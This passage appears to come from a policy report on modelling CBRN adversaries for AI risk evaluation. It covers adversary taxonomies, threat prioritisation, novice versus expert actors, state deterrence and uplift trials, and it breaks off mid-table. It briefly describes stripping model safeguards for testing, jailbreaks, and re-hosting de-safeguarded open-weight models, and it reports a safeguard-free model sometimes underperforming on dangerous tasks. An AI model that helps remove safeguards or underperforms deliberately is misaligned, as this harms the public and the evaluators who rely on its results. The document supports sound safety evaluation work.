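A group's structure and headcount can place it in different tiers. Nine people who share every task and have no leader fit C1 by structure but C2 by number. Structure is the better guide because Zhang's argument for the attribute is about what organisation makes possible. If nobody specialises, a group of nine gains little from its size except extra labour.

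Operational infrastructure covers the physical and digital assets an adversary can already use. Zhang divides the scale at three points: whether the adversary has access to anything the public doesn't, whether they control it themselves, and whether it operates at large scale. The distinction between access and control comes from the Diamond Model, a method for analysing computer intrusions, which separates equipment an attacker owns from equipment that belongs to an intermediary. A university researcher may have access to better equipment than a small private laboratory has, but the university can withdraw that access.

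Money is a separate attribute because it determines what an adversary could acquire, rather than what they have now. Someone with $5 million but no laboratory could buy equipment and hire people, while someone with a laboratory but no savings could not, even if neither could go far at present.

### Money and planning time

Zhang set the financial tiers by looking for clusters in what past attackers spent, then compared the boundaries with current prices. The main source is Emilie Oftedal's study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. Zhang based the higher tiers on larger operations. In 2026 dollars, the September 11 attacks cost about $900,000, which puts them in F3, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin programme, which puts it in F5. Zhang calls the top tier preliminary because so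 few cases reach it.

These figures measure spending, but Zhang defines the attribute as the money available. A wealthy person who carries out a cheap attack would look poor in the data. The examples in the lower tiers are also conventional attacks, including a stabbing and two attempted bombings. Most terrorists in the sample spent little on attacks of that kind, but a chemical or biological attempt might cost more, and the same people might have been able to raise more money.

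For planning time, Zhang relies on the American Terrorism Study, which covers 1980 to 2016. Only 272 of its 1,360 cases, exactly a fifth, had usable information about timing. Among those:

- about 5% involved less than a day of planning;
- one in five involved no more than ten days;
- half took longer than about 95 days;
- a quarter took longer than 285 days;
- 98% concluded within three years.

Zhang misstates the interquartile range (the middle half of the cases) as 20 to roughly 95 days. The quartile boundaries Zhang then gives are 20, 95 and 285 days, so the range should be 20 to 285 days. The shorter range would make long plots seem much rarer than they were.

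Planning times could also be different in the missing four-fifths of cases. Researchers reconstruct planning from court records, financial transactions and witness testimony, and an attack one person planned in a week may leave less evidence than a conspiracy lasting a year. If so, planning times in the usable cases would be longer than is typical. The bias could run the other way if long plots were better hidden.

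The second source for the time tiers is the security company Mandiant's annual report on computer intrusions, which puts the median "dwell time" in 2025 at fourteen days. Dwell time is the number of days an intruder spends inside a system before someone notices, whereas the terrorism data covers preparation before an attack. Zhang acknowledges this difference and uses both sources only as rough guides. The terrorism data is much more relevant to chemical and biological threats.

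The time tiers are narrowest for short durations, where these threats are least likely to fall. Two of the five tiers cover plans of up to a week, partly because Zhang expects AI to shorten timelines. T5 covers everything beyond six months, including at least a quarter of the terrorism cases, so a seven-month plot gets the same code as a twenty-year state programme.

### A worked profile, entry by entry

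Zhang's example of a CBRN adversary is a "radicalized graduate researcher", coded [S2, P3, C1, I2, F1, T4]. Zhang describes this person as ideologically committed, with graduate training in microbiology, access to a shared university laboratory, little money, and minimal experience of AI beyond consumer products. The researcher works alone and has pursued the objective for several months.

- **S2, skill with AI.** This code is for someone who deploys and controls their own model. The description is of someone who uses consumer interfaces, which fits S1 better.
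- **P3, domain knowledge.** This means some specific expertise and the ability to plan an approach. It fits if the domain is weapons development, where the researcher has no practical experience. In ordinary microbiology, a researcher who troubleshoots experiments independently would be at P4.
- **C1, organisation.** The person works alone. Colleagues who share the laboratory don't count, because they are not part of the plan.
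- **I2, infrastructure.** The laboratory is closed to the public, but the university controls it and could withdraw access.
- **F1, money.** This means less than $1,000. The description mentions only "limited financial resources", which could just as easily mean a few thousand dollars and a code of F2.
- **T4, time.** This covers one to six months, which fits "several months".

The one-digit mistake over S2 matters because the code and the description call for different safeguards. A developer who relied on the code would plan for someone running a model privately, beyond the reach of any company's filters, while one who relied on the description would plan for an ordinary customer whose account the company could monitor.

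Zhang's other worked example is a small criminal group involved in cyberattacks. Zhang codes the group's skill as S3, "Advanced", but describes it as having "intermediate technical fluency", and "Intermediate" is the name of S2. In both examples, the code is one tier higher than the description supports. Since Zhang designed the scale and still misapplied it in both published examples, other users probably will too. A second person coding each profile from the description alone would have had a good chance of catching both errors.

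The method still has advantages over a label. Nobody could have found these mistakes if Zhang had called the researcher "moderately capable". Blank entries in the matrix also make omissions easy to spot. From Anthropic's example of a CB-2 team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, an evaluator could fill in the entries for money and domain knowledge, but would still have to ask about the team's skill with AI, its laboratory and its deadline.

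### RAND's single scale

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) takes a simpler approach, sorting potential thieves into five "operational capacity" categories. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reuses the categories unchanged for people who might steal a company's research ideas.

| Category | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access |
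|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None beforehand |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal equipment, no access to the target |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure; insiders have fewer resources but real access |
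| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state support |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level access developed over decades |

Each category includes all the capacities of the ones before it. This suits a security team, which needs to know how strong its defences should be and can reasonably expect protection against OC4 to work against OC3 too. RAND acknowledges that attackers vary in ways a single scale can't capture, and encourages readers to adapt the categories to the operations that worry them.

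Putting the graduate researcher in a single category would lose information. This person's budget and lack of accomplices suggest OC1, but several months of effort matches OC3. In its lower categories, RAND grades skill in information security, and the researcher may have none. Any single category would either overstate the researcher's money or understate the time they would spend, and none would record their knowledge of microbiology, which is the main reason to worry about them.

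RAND puts criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees together in OC3 because defending against them takes a similar level of investment, although the measures only partly overlap. This grouping is sensible for planning a security budget but would be poor for planning a misuse test, because a ten-person team and a lone employee would ask a model for very different kinds of help.

An adversary's success also depends on how careful the defender is, not just on the adversary's capacity. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted judged several methods of stealing research ideas feasible even for OC1, mainly because those methods exploit the defender's mistakes. A weak adversary may therefore do better against a careless organisation than a strong one would against a careful one.

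### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Shanghai AI Lab

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, developed a scheme specifically for AI and biological misuse. As Zhang describes it, CLTR's 2024 work separates individuals from groups and grades each on four abilities: AI research, training foundation models, customising models, and biological research. The first three are AI skills that Zhang's S4 combines. Separating them would help a developer decide whether to release an open-weight model, since far more people can customise a model than train one.

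Describing actors well doesn't settle which ones deserve attention. Richard Moulange, who co-wrote CLTR's scheme, argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that work on AI and biology has focused on the wrong threat actors.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) analyses three things together: the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability. The environment includes who uses the model, which rules apply and what oversight exists. The threat source is where the harm would come from, in this case the adversary, and the enabling capability is what the model contributes. The laboratory uses combinations of the three to define "red lines", which are intolerable outcomes, and "yellow lines", which are early warnings.

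This scheme captures whether the developer can watch for misuse, which a list of personal attributes misses. The graduate researcher has the same skills, money and time whether a model is closed or open-weight, but the developer can watch for misuse only when the model is closed. An evaluator using Zhang's matrix would have to record that difference separately.

Naming the three dimensions is much easier than specifying them. When Shanghai AI Lab assessed 18 models in July 2025, it could not rule out that most had crossed its yellow line for biological and chemical risks, and said any stronger claim would require detailed threat modelling. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* the following February with new work on five other risks, including cyberattacks and self-replication, but did not repeat the biological and chemical assessment.

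In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.AI added a fourth dimension, societal resilience, in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They also argue that the risk of misuse is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes so much computing power and expertise.

That conclusion is sound for the first person who removes a model's safeguards, but weaker for everyone who later uses the altered copy. In Zhang's terms, the first person may need to be at S4, but somebody else could host the altered model behind an ordinary chat window for people at S1 to use. The expense of running a very large model gives some protection by limiting the number of hosts, but it doesn't limit the users to people with money or technical skill.

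### Limits of the tiers

Zhang's data on money and time comes largely from people who planned conventional attacks without AI. This is a reasonable starting point because so few chemical and biological cases exist. But an evaluator who gives a future adversary the typical budget and patience of a past one is assuming that AI will not change who makes the attempt, which is part of what threat modeling should determine.

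The cut-offs are also somewhat arbitrary. An adversary with $49,000 is in a different tier from one with $51,000, but the same tier as one with $1,001. Zhang attributes the boundaries to natural clusters in the spending data, yet three of the four ($1,000, $1 million and $10 million) match budget limits in RAND's scheme, one of Zhang's sources. Zhang may have relied on round numbers and precedent as much as on the data. The arbitrary cut-offs do little harm if evaluators treat the tiers as shorthand and also give the actual figure.

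The six attributes are less independent than the matrix implies. Zhang suggests changing one while holding the others constant, but many of the 12,500 combinations the tiers allow don't describe a realistic adversary. For example, a lone person with less than $1,000 will not be running large-scale facilities, and someone who has only ever worked alone can't have much communal tacit knowledge. After changing one attribute, an evaluator should check that the other five still make sense.

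Zhang gives no rule for combining the six tiers into a ranking, and says no single tier should decide the overall risk. Adding up the tier numbers would be a mistake, because nothing in the evidence suggests that a step from F4 to F5 matters as much as a step from P1 to P2.

A more serious omission is motive. Without its title, [S2, P3, C1, I2, F1, T4] could describe thousands of harmless doctoral students who work alone in shared laboratories on tight budgets. Only the word "radicalized" and the remark about ideological commitment make the profile a threat, and neither appears in the code. Zhang deliberately excluded motive by defining the attributes as capacities. The code can specify an adversary for a test, but nobody should use it to decide which real people are dangerous. Motive may also change, since Ackerman and colleagues point out that access to a model could make someone more confident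 of success and so more willing to try.

Finally, no published study has tested whether different evaluators apply the tiers in the same way. Zhang checked the taxonomy against thirteen conditions from a standard method for building classifications, such as conciseness and distinct categories, but none of them concerns whether two people would give the same adversary the same code. Zhang also proposes that outside auditors check whether a developer has addressed all six attributes, but an entry can still be wrong, as the S2 in the worked profile was.

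Zhang argues for a shared taxonomy using the example of six agencies that rate companies on environmental and social performance. The correlations between their scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, and differences in which attributes they chose to rate accounted for 38% of the disagreement. This suggests how much a common list like Zhang's could help, though it would not address the other causes of disagreement.

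Researchers could test for consistency with little effort by giving a dozen evaluators the same written descriptions, asking each to code them independently, and measuring how often they agree. Without such a test, if two developers publish different codes for a "low-skilled" actor, outsiders can't tell whether the developers have different people in mind or interpret the tiers differently.

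## Deciding which adversaries and aims come first

Zhang's six attributes leave out motive, but ranking adversaries requires it. A doomsday cult and a government that wants to frighten its neighbours might have equally capable laboratories, yet only the cult is likely to release something it can't control. An adversary's aim affects which weapons are useful, how much harm is enough, and who would plausibly try.

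### How an aim narrows the field

| Aim | What counts as success | Who plausibly has this aim |
|---|---|---|
| Mass casualties | Many deaths, perhaps on the attacker's own side too | Apocalyptic groups, individuals intent on mass murder, states at war |
| Coercion | Others believe the threat and give way | Organised groups and states with a demand to make |
| Assassination | One person dies, or a few | States, insiders, people with a private grudge |
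| Disruption | Fear, illness or closed buildings | Extremists, criminals, groups with a local purpose |
| State deterrence | Rival governments hold back | States |

A disease that spreads from person to person suits very few of these aims. A separatist movement that released one would infect its own supporters, and a government would infect its own citizens. Such a weapon is mostly useful to people who welcome indiscriminate death and to states that believe they could protect their own population. Many violent extremists would have no use for it even if AI made it easy to obtain.

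Coercion doesn't require a working weapon. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, describes a Chechen separatist leader who threatened to acquire biological weapons from a Soviet laboratory unless Russia released political prisoners. The threat's force depended on whether Russia believed him. A model could increase this kind of risk by making a bluff more convincing, and a test of laboratory skill would not detect that.

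Evaluators also choose an aim, sometimes without saying so, when they set a minimum size of harm. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) covers only scenarios aimed at 100 or more casualties. That minimum excludes nearly all assassinations. It would probably also exclude the 2001 anthrax letters, which made 22 people ill and killed five of them. A minimum makes sense for a company concerned with catastrophes, but the adversaries it excludes may still be dangerous.

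### Three attacks

In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated restaurant food in The Dalles, Oregon, and made 751 people ill. Nobody died. The group ran a large commune nearby and wanted its candidates to win a county election, so a small circle of leaders planned to keep other residents from voting. They had money, a medical laboratory and a trained nurse. The plan failed, and investigators did not establish that the outbreak was deliberate until the following year, when Rajneesh publicly accused his former deputies.

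The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had far more money and far more violent ambitions. Its leader prophesied an apocalyptic war, and its recruits included people with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology. Righetti estimates that it spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction, out of a fortune of at least $500 million. That is less than Zhang's figure for its sarin programme alone, so both numbers are rough. Aum's biological attacks caused no known deaths. Its two main nerve-agent attacks, in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killed more than twenty people and injured thousands. Despite the prophecy, both attacks had narrower aims. The first was meant to stop judges from ruling against the cult in a land dispute, and the second to disrupt an expected police raid.

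The anthrax letters of 2001 went to news organisations and two US senators. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a senior scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, had acted alone in sending them. He died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence was not conclusive on its own. Investigators suggested that he wanted to revive support for a vaccine programme he had worked on. If they were right, he needed specialist skill and access to a secure laboratory, but he aimed to cause alarm rather than mass death.

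These cases show that trained people sometimes attempt such attacks, that a rich organisation can fail to make a biological weapon, and that a group with apocalyptic beliefs may attack for mundane reasons. They also show why an evaluator shouldn't infer an adversary's aim from the weapon.

These cases can't establish how often each kind of adversary attempts an attack. By a standard rule of thumb, *n* years without an event rule out only annual probabilities above roughly 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. No terrorist is known to have caused an epidemic in the 42 years since the Oregon attack, which excludes annual probabilities above about 7%. Both 5% and one in a million would fit that record. The record also omits attempts that nobody noticed, and all three attackers worked without AI.

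None of the three was a lone novice, and both sides of the dispute over priorities can cite that fact. It might mean that unskilled people rarely want such weapons, in which case AI would change little. Or it might mean that they want them but can't make them, in which case AI could change a great deal.

### Why Anthropic puts pandemics ahead of chemical attacks

Anthropic published its criteria for ranking threats in February 2026. It looks for high potential damage combined with high likelihood, a clear role for AI, and scenarios that survive comparison with history. It also gives more weight to threats that come with little warning, because a developer can't learn from early failures. The first criterion is a matter of expected harm:

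expected harm = sum over outcomes of (probability × size of harm)

Suppose a chemical attack that kills 50 people is a hundred times as likely as a biological attack that kills a million. The expected harm from the biological attack is still 200 times as great, so it would rank first even if the estimate of its likelihood were much too high.

Anthropic uses this reasoning to put biological threats with pandemic potential first, even if attempts are rare. To show the scale of possible harm, it cites a projection that COVID-19 would cost the world economy $28 trillion in lost output between 2020 and 2025. It argues that a chemical attacker would probably need many smaller attacks to do catastrophic damage, which would give the authorities chances to intervene. It also argues that AI could remove the shortages of knowledge and skill that hold back biological attackers in particular. In September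 2025, Anthropic wrote that advances in biotechnology may already have lowered some of the material barriers, making know-how a larger share of the barriers that remain.

Ranking by expected harm can put any threat first if someone imagines a large enough disaster. Anthropic's historical criterion is meant to prevent this by giving lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging, "unless there are specific reasons to expect AI to change historical patterns". On the historical record alone, chemical weapons would come first, since Aum killed people with chemicals and failed with biology. Putting biological weapons first therefore depends on the exception, which requires evidence that AI eases the biological bottleneck.

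Which threats come first also depends on the adversary. CB-1, Anthropic's threat model for known weapons, covers people with basic training and limited resources. They are the least able to carry out the most damaging kind of attack, and only a few of them would have any reason to want a pandemic. Chemical threats should perhaps rank higher in a threat model about ordinary extremists than in one about the worst possible outcome. Anthropic says it will keep examining chemical threats.

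Sceptics question whether biology deserves so much attention. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the published evidence and found much of it speculative. It objected that most studies tested access to information, an early stage of an attack, and that none had linked this access to the later stages. This criticism of the reasoning still applies, but the paper's reassurance about the models is outdated, because by 2025 several major developers could not rule out that their models would give novices meaningful help (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

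Novel weapons raise the same trade-off between likelihood and harm in a more extreme form. Anthropic reasons that a catastrophe would require a well-resourced group to try to develop such a weapon in breach of international agreements, succeed, and then release it on purpose or by accident. It considers each event plausible but the whole sequence highly unlikely. For instance, if each event had a one in ten chance, all three would have a one in a thousand chance. The company still treats this as a priority because someone could design such a weapon to be worse than any natural pandemic.

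For novel weapons, likelihood and severity are both guesses, and Anthropic calls the threat model "inherently uncertain". In February it had not worked out in detail which kinds of AI help would matter most. Ranking novel weapons high is therefore a good reason to fund better threat modelling, but a weaker reason for broad restrictions, which Anthropic warned could hold back beneficial life sciences research.

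### Radiological and nuclear adversaries

Anthropic says it focuses on chemical and biological weapons because knowledge can greatly speed up work on them, whereas people who want radiological or nuclear weapons mainly lack materials. Of these four weapon types, a policy framework on Anthropic's website names only biological weapons among its priority risks.

The argument about materials is little help in identifying who might seek a radiological source, or why. The best-known radiological murder is that of Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian security officer, in London in 2006. A British public inquiry concluded that two men had poisoned him, probably on the orders of Russia's security service. The killers had state backing and needed no help from AI. An extremist who wanted to close a city centre would be a very different adversary, aiming for disruption and perhaps causing few deaths.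 A threat model that covers only attacks above a minimum number of casualties could exclude that extremist.

The main public example of nuclear work by an AI developer is a classifier that Anthropic built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that the classifier had separated worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in preliminary tests. The partnership gave the company access to classified expertise. But the announcement described the conversations and not the people having them, so outsiders can't tell whether the partners had a student, a smuggler or a government engineer in mind.

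Even a larger literature may not produce agreement on how to rank threats. Researchers studied nuclear terrorism long before chatbots existed, yet Righetti notes that two of the field's best-known analysts, Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, reached vastly different conclusions about the risk. More published threat models would at least show where such disagreements come from.

### Novices or experts

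The simplest argument for putting novices first is that there are so many of them. A commenter on *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, supposes that one person in a million would kill millions if given the chance. That would be 300 people among 300 million Americans, but 0.2 among 200,000 people with biology doctorates. On those numbers, an expert's attempt would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice's for experts to pose an equal threat.

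Novices also have the most room to improve. Righetti concentrates on lone actors partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves more for AI to change. His category covers up to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, whatever their education, so it includes experts as well as novices. He gives Ivins as an example.

*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues for the opposite priority, putting people with some expertise ahead of novices. Aum's scientists and the suspected sender of the anthrax letters were trained. People with some expertise know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so they will benefit from a better model before novices do. The essay warns that developers who wait until novices succeed in tests may not notice when help to experts becomes dangerous.

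This is a good argument for testing experts early, but experts could benefit first and still be too few to pose the larger risk.

A better argument for putting experts first is that small gains matter more to people who can already act. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, while organised groups can combine that information with the skills and facilities they already have. States gain less relative to what they can already do, but a modest improvement may have larger consequences. Insiders are a separate problem because they can get around checks that would stop an outsider, and an employee with legitimate access to a dangerous pathogen may need very little from a model.

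Those who put novices first can reply that many skilled adversaries don't need AI, so the model isn't what makes them dangerous, and that expertise and money have often achieved little. According to Eukaryote Writes Blog's summary of Ouagrham-Gormley's history of weapons programmes, the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes, as well as Aum's, all produced disappointing military results despite enormous spending. Secrecy was part of the problem, because it kept managers from checking what their staff told them. AI might not fix that, although a private model could advise isolated scientists without requiring them to trust another person.

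Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, use a mathematical model to compare powerful and weak actors. In the model, an attacker must succeed at every step in a series. Powerful actors are more likely to succeed at each step, but weak actors greatly outnumber them. When there are many steps, the most likely perpetrator is a powerful actor, because small differences in the chance of success at each step multiply. As the number of steps falls, weaker actors quickly become the more likely perpetrators.

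AI could have a similar effect by making steps easier, as the following example with invented numbers illustrates. It uses the forum reader's ratio of 1,500 willing novices to one willing expert and assumes seven independent steps.

| | Novices, before AI | Novices, with AI | Experts, before AI | Experts, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People willing to try | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of success at each step | 30% | 45% | 90% | 95% |
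| Chance of completing all seven | 0.02% | 0.37% | 48% | 70% |
| Expected successes | 0.33 | 5.6 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

Each novice is still unlikely to succeed, and the expert's chance of success rises by far more in absolute terms. But the novices as a group go from being a smaller threat than the expert to a much larger one.

A single hard step can reverse this result. If AI leaves novices with a 0.1% chance at one of the seven steps, their expected successes fall to about 0.01, and the expert is again the main concern. Sandberg and Nelson likewise find that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits an actor most. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether there is still a step that novices almost never pass, however good the advice.

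Tacit knowledge is the barrier people usually name, as the bioengineer Drew Endy does in the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think this barrier is weaker than people assume. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. His case is a counterexample to the idea that only trained chemists can do such work, but it involved explosives rather than biology, and it is one success among an unknown number of failures.

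Predictions about amateurs have also been wrong before. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, published in 2014, traces the fear of home-made pathogens to articles from 2003 onwards and treats the threat from amateur biologists as a myth. But those forecasts were about cheaper kits and equipment, while an AI assistant that answers questions addresses a different obstacle. The earlier failures are a good reason to ask for evidence behind new forecasts, but not to assume that they will fail too.

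The choice between novices and experts also leaves out the people in between. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. They far outnumber specialists. Another reader of the forum essay likewise expects the main uplift in 2027 and 2028 to go to people with a bachelor's degree who are good at using AI. Anthropic's CB-1 definition already covers this group, since it gives an undergraduate science degree as an example, but a test that recruits only people with no biology training would miss it.

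The old pairing of novices with chatbots and experts with biological design tools is also less neat than it once was. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that coding agents could help people modify or build harmful biological tools, not just run existing ones.

CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that the people Anthropic blocked in the cases it disclosed in September 2026 were scientists, which gives some support for putting expert adversaries first.

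The best order for ranking adversaries depends partly on who is ranking them. A company that sells access to a chatbot can do a lot to stop novices and people with some training, since many of them would have to use its product or a similar one. It can do much less about an insider's access to a laboratory or a government's weapons programme. Such a company can reasonably design its everyday safeguards around less skilled users while running tests with experts for early warning. A government that copied this order would neglect the adversaries that only governments can restrain.

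### Deterrence and export controls against states

States vary hugely in capability. Righetti cites estimates that South Africa spent $30 million on its biological weapons programme and Iraq $80 million, while the Soviet Union spent $35 billion. Aum spent more on its weapons than South Africa did. But even a poor state, unlike a rich cult, can use public institutions, shelter its scientists from the police and keep a programme going for decades.

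Model safeguards are a weak barrier to such an adversary, which can do without a company's product or try to steal it. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that most attackers would find its model weights difficult to steal, but it excluded state-backed attackers from that judgement. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, writes that chatbots aren't the key AI tools for biological design, and that state actors, companies and even some university laboratories could work at the necessary scale. He doubts that stronger safeguards on frontier models would prevent biological threats in the way they might prevent cyberattacks.

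Safeguards can still slow a state down, although a government that loses an account still has its laboratory. Monitoring can also reveal what a state's scientists are working on. Barmann (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says It Shut Down Several Efforts to Use Claude to Develop* that one of the efforts Anthropic shut down in 2026 involved a foreign military laboratory.

Deterrence influences a state's decision to build or use a weapon. A government has territory, trade and leaders who want to survive, so other governments can threaten it with sanctions or retaliation. A lone attacker who expects to die has none of these to threaten. Deterrence can also work by making an attack pointless, for example through vaccines and treatments that limit the damage. An essay from the Hoover Institution argues that leadership in biotechnology is necessary to dissuade others from using it to cause harm.

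A deterrent threat is credible only if investigators can identify who was responsible. That is difficult when a deliberate outbreak resembles a natural one, as the Oregon case showed on a small scale. Deterring use also doesn't prevent accidents, such as the 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk, which killed dozens of people. Addressing that risk requires persuading states not to run weapons programmes at all.

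The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons programmes but, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, has no inspection system to check compliance. Governments may come to want biological weapons as a deterrent. *Biosafety and biosecurity challenges during the COVID-19 pandemic and beyond* describes two scenarios from a think tank, one in which the damage from COVID-19 leads many nations to want such a deterrent and another in which fear of future outbreaks strengthens cooperation.

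Export controls restrict equipment and materials that AI advice can't replace. More than forty countries coordinate their licences for items with both civilian and weapons uses through an informal arrangement called the Australia Group. A refused licence can delay a programme however good its AI is, and a suspicious order can alert intelligence services. The controls work less well against a country with its own biotechnology industry, because it can make much of the equipment itself and has legitimate reasons to buy the rest.

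## Testing what AI adds for a given adversary

A developer that has ranked its adversaries still doesn't know how much a model would help each of them. The usual way to find out is an uplift trial, in which researchers give one group the model and a similar group only ordinary resources, such as the internet, then set both the same task. The groups represent the same adversary with and without AI, so the description of the adversary determines most of the trial's design.

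| Design choice | A novice repeating known work | A well-resourced team attempting something new |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | People with basic scientific schooling and little laboratory practice | Scientists with doctorates, working with AI specialists |
| Comparison group | Similar people without AI | Similar teams without AI, and teams that include a leading specialist |
| Time | Weeks or months | Months or longer |
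| Tools | Ordinary software and modest equipment | Equipped facilities, computing power, biological design tools |
| Model access | The public product, and a version without safeguards if a jailbreak is plausible | A version without safeguards, because the team might steal the model |

The comparison group deserves the most care. When the adversary is a novice, testers want to know how much the model improves the odds of success, so the right comparison is people without AI. Anthropic's threat model for novel weapons, CB-2, concerns whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist. Comparing teams with and without the model can't settle that, because the model could help a great deal and still leave the team far behind the specialist, so testers also need to include teams that have such a specialist.

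Trials usually give participants much less time than a real adversary would have. Half of the terrorist plots in Zhang's data took longer than about 95 days, whereas several of Anthropic's trials allow 16 hours of work. A short trial could understate the model's value to a patient adversary, who would have time to learn to use it well, or overstate it, because people without AI might catch up if they had another month.

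Testers often remove a model's safeguards, since a refusal would hide what the model can do. The results then apply to an adversary who has stolen the model or defeated its safeguards, rather than to an ordinary customer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that even the "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards, occasionally refused or underperformed on dangerous biology tasks.

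### Four kinds of test

The Frontier Model Forum sorts biosafety tests into benchmarks, red-team exercises and controlled studies. Controlled studies can be done on paper or in a laboratory, and the results differ so much that the two are best considered separately.

| Test | What testers measure | Adversary it can represent | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set (benchmark) | The model's own answers | None directly | Whether a user could ask the question or apply the answer |
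| Expert red-teaming | Experts' ratings of the model's help | A trained specialist | How someone without that training would fare |
| Planning trial | Written plans made with and without the model | Anyone whom testers can recruit | Whether the person could carry out the plan |
| Laboratory trial | Physical work with and without the model | Someone who already has a laboratory | Getting the laboratory and materials, and avoiding attention |

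Question sets are easy enough to run on every model, and they are most useful when a model does badly, because a model that can't answer basic questions about a subject is unlikely to guide a novice through it. A high score is much weaker evidence that a model could help a novice, since no novice takes part in the test.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (RAND, 2024) compared attack plans that teams drafted with and without a language model, and found no statistically significant difference in the plans' viability. Models have improved so much since then that the result is weak evidence about current ones, but planning trials still use this design.

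### Novices on paper

In 2025, Anthropic gave people two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model without safeguards. Staff at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The internet-only group averaged 25%, people using Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and those using the stronger Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, or 2.53 times the internet-only score. Anthropic's threshold for stronger safeguards was 2.8 times.

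Opus 4 therefore scored below the threshold, but the gap was within the trial's margin of error. With controls at 25%, the threshold corresponds to a score of 70%. Anthropic reported Opus 4's score as 63% plus or minus 13 points, so the true figure could have been on either side of the threshold. The company's decision to turn on stronger protections as a precaution was reasonable given that uncertainty.

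A threshold expressed as a ratio also depends heavily on how well the control group does. If the controls had averaged 40%, a perfect plan would have scored only 2.5 times as much, so no model could have reached the 2.8 threshold. A developer that reused this threshold with better-educated participants would be applying a different standard.

Every participant who used Opus 4 still made critical failures. A score of 63% is a share of the marks available, so it doesn't mean a 63% chance of obtaining a weapon.

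In February 2026, Anthropic reserved uplift trials for models below its frontier, to decide whether they could have lighter safeguards. For Opus 4.6, released that month, it therefore reported the trial result from Opus 4. The company later ran uplift trials on its strongest models as well, including Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. By September, it had reversed its priority and could skip the trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment of risk.

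The AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio ran a broader trial on computer-based work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that, across eight sets of biology questions and tasks, novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet.

That average combines two different groups. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python, did the longer coding and agent-based tasks, typically one each. The groups represent different adversaries, and neither attempted the other's tasks, so a reader can't separate the effect of the people from the effect of the tasks. The first group's many answers also came from only ten people, whose individual habits could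 easily affect the result.

### Novices in the laboratory

The best evidence on physical work comes from a randomised trial by Active Site, a research organisation. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people worked alone on five laboratory tasks. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio paid for the study and advised on its design, but had no authority over it.

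The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours. Most participants were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. The researchers gave everyone four hours of training in using language models, then randomly assigned 77 people to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked. Participants received objectives but no instructions, and had to work out which supplies to use. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

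The main outcome was whether a person completed a core sequence of three tasks. The table includes what the researchers and a separate panel of forecasters expected.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
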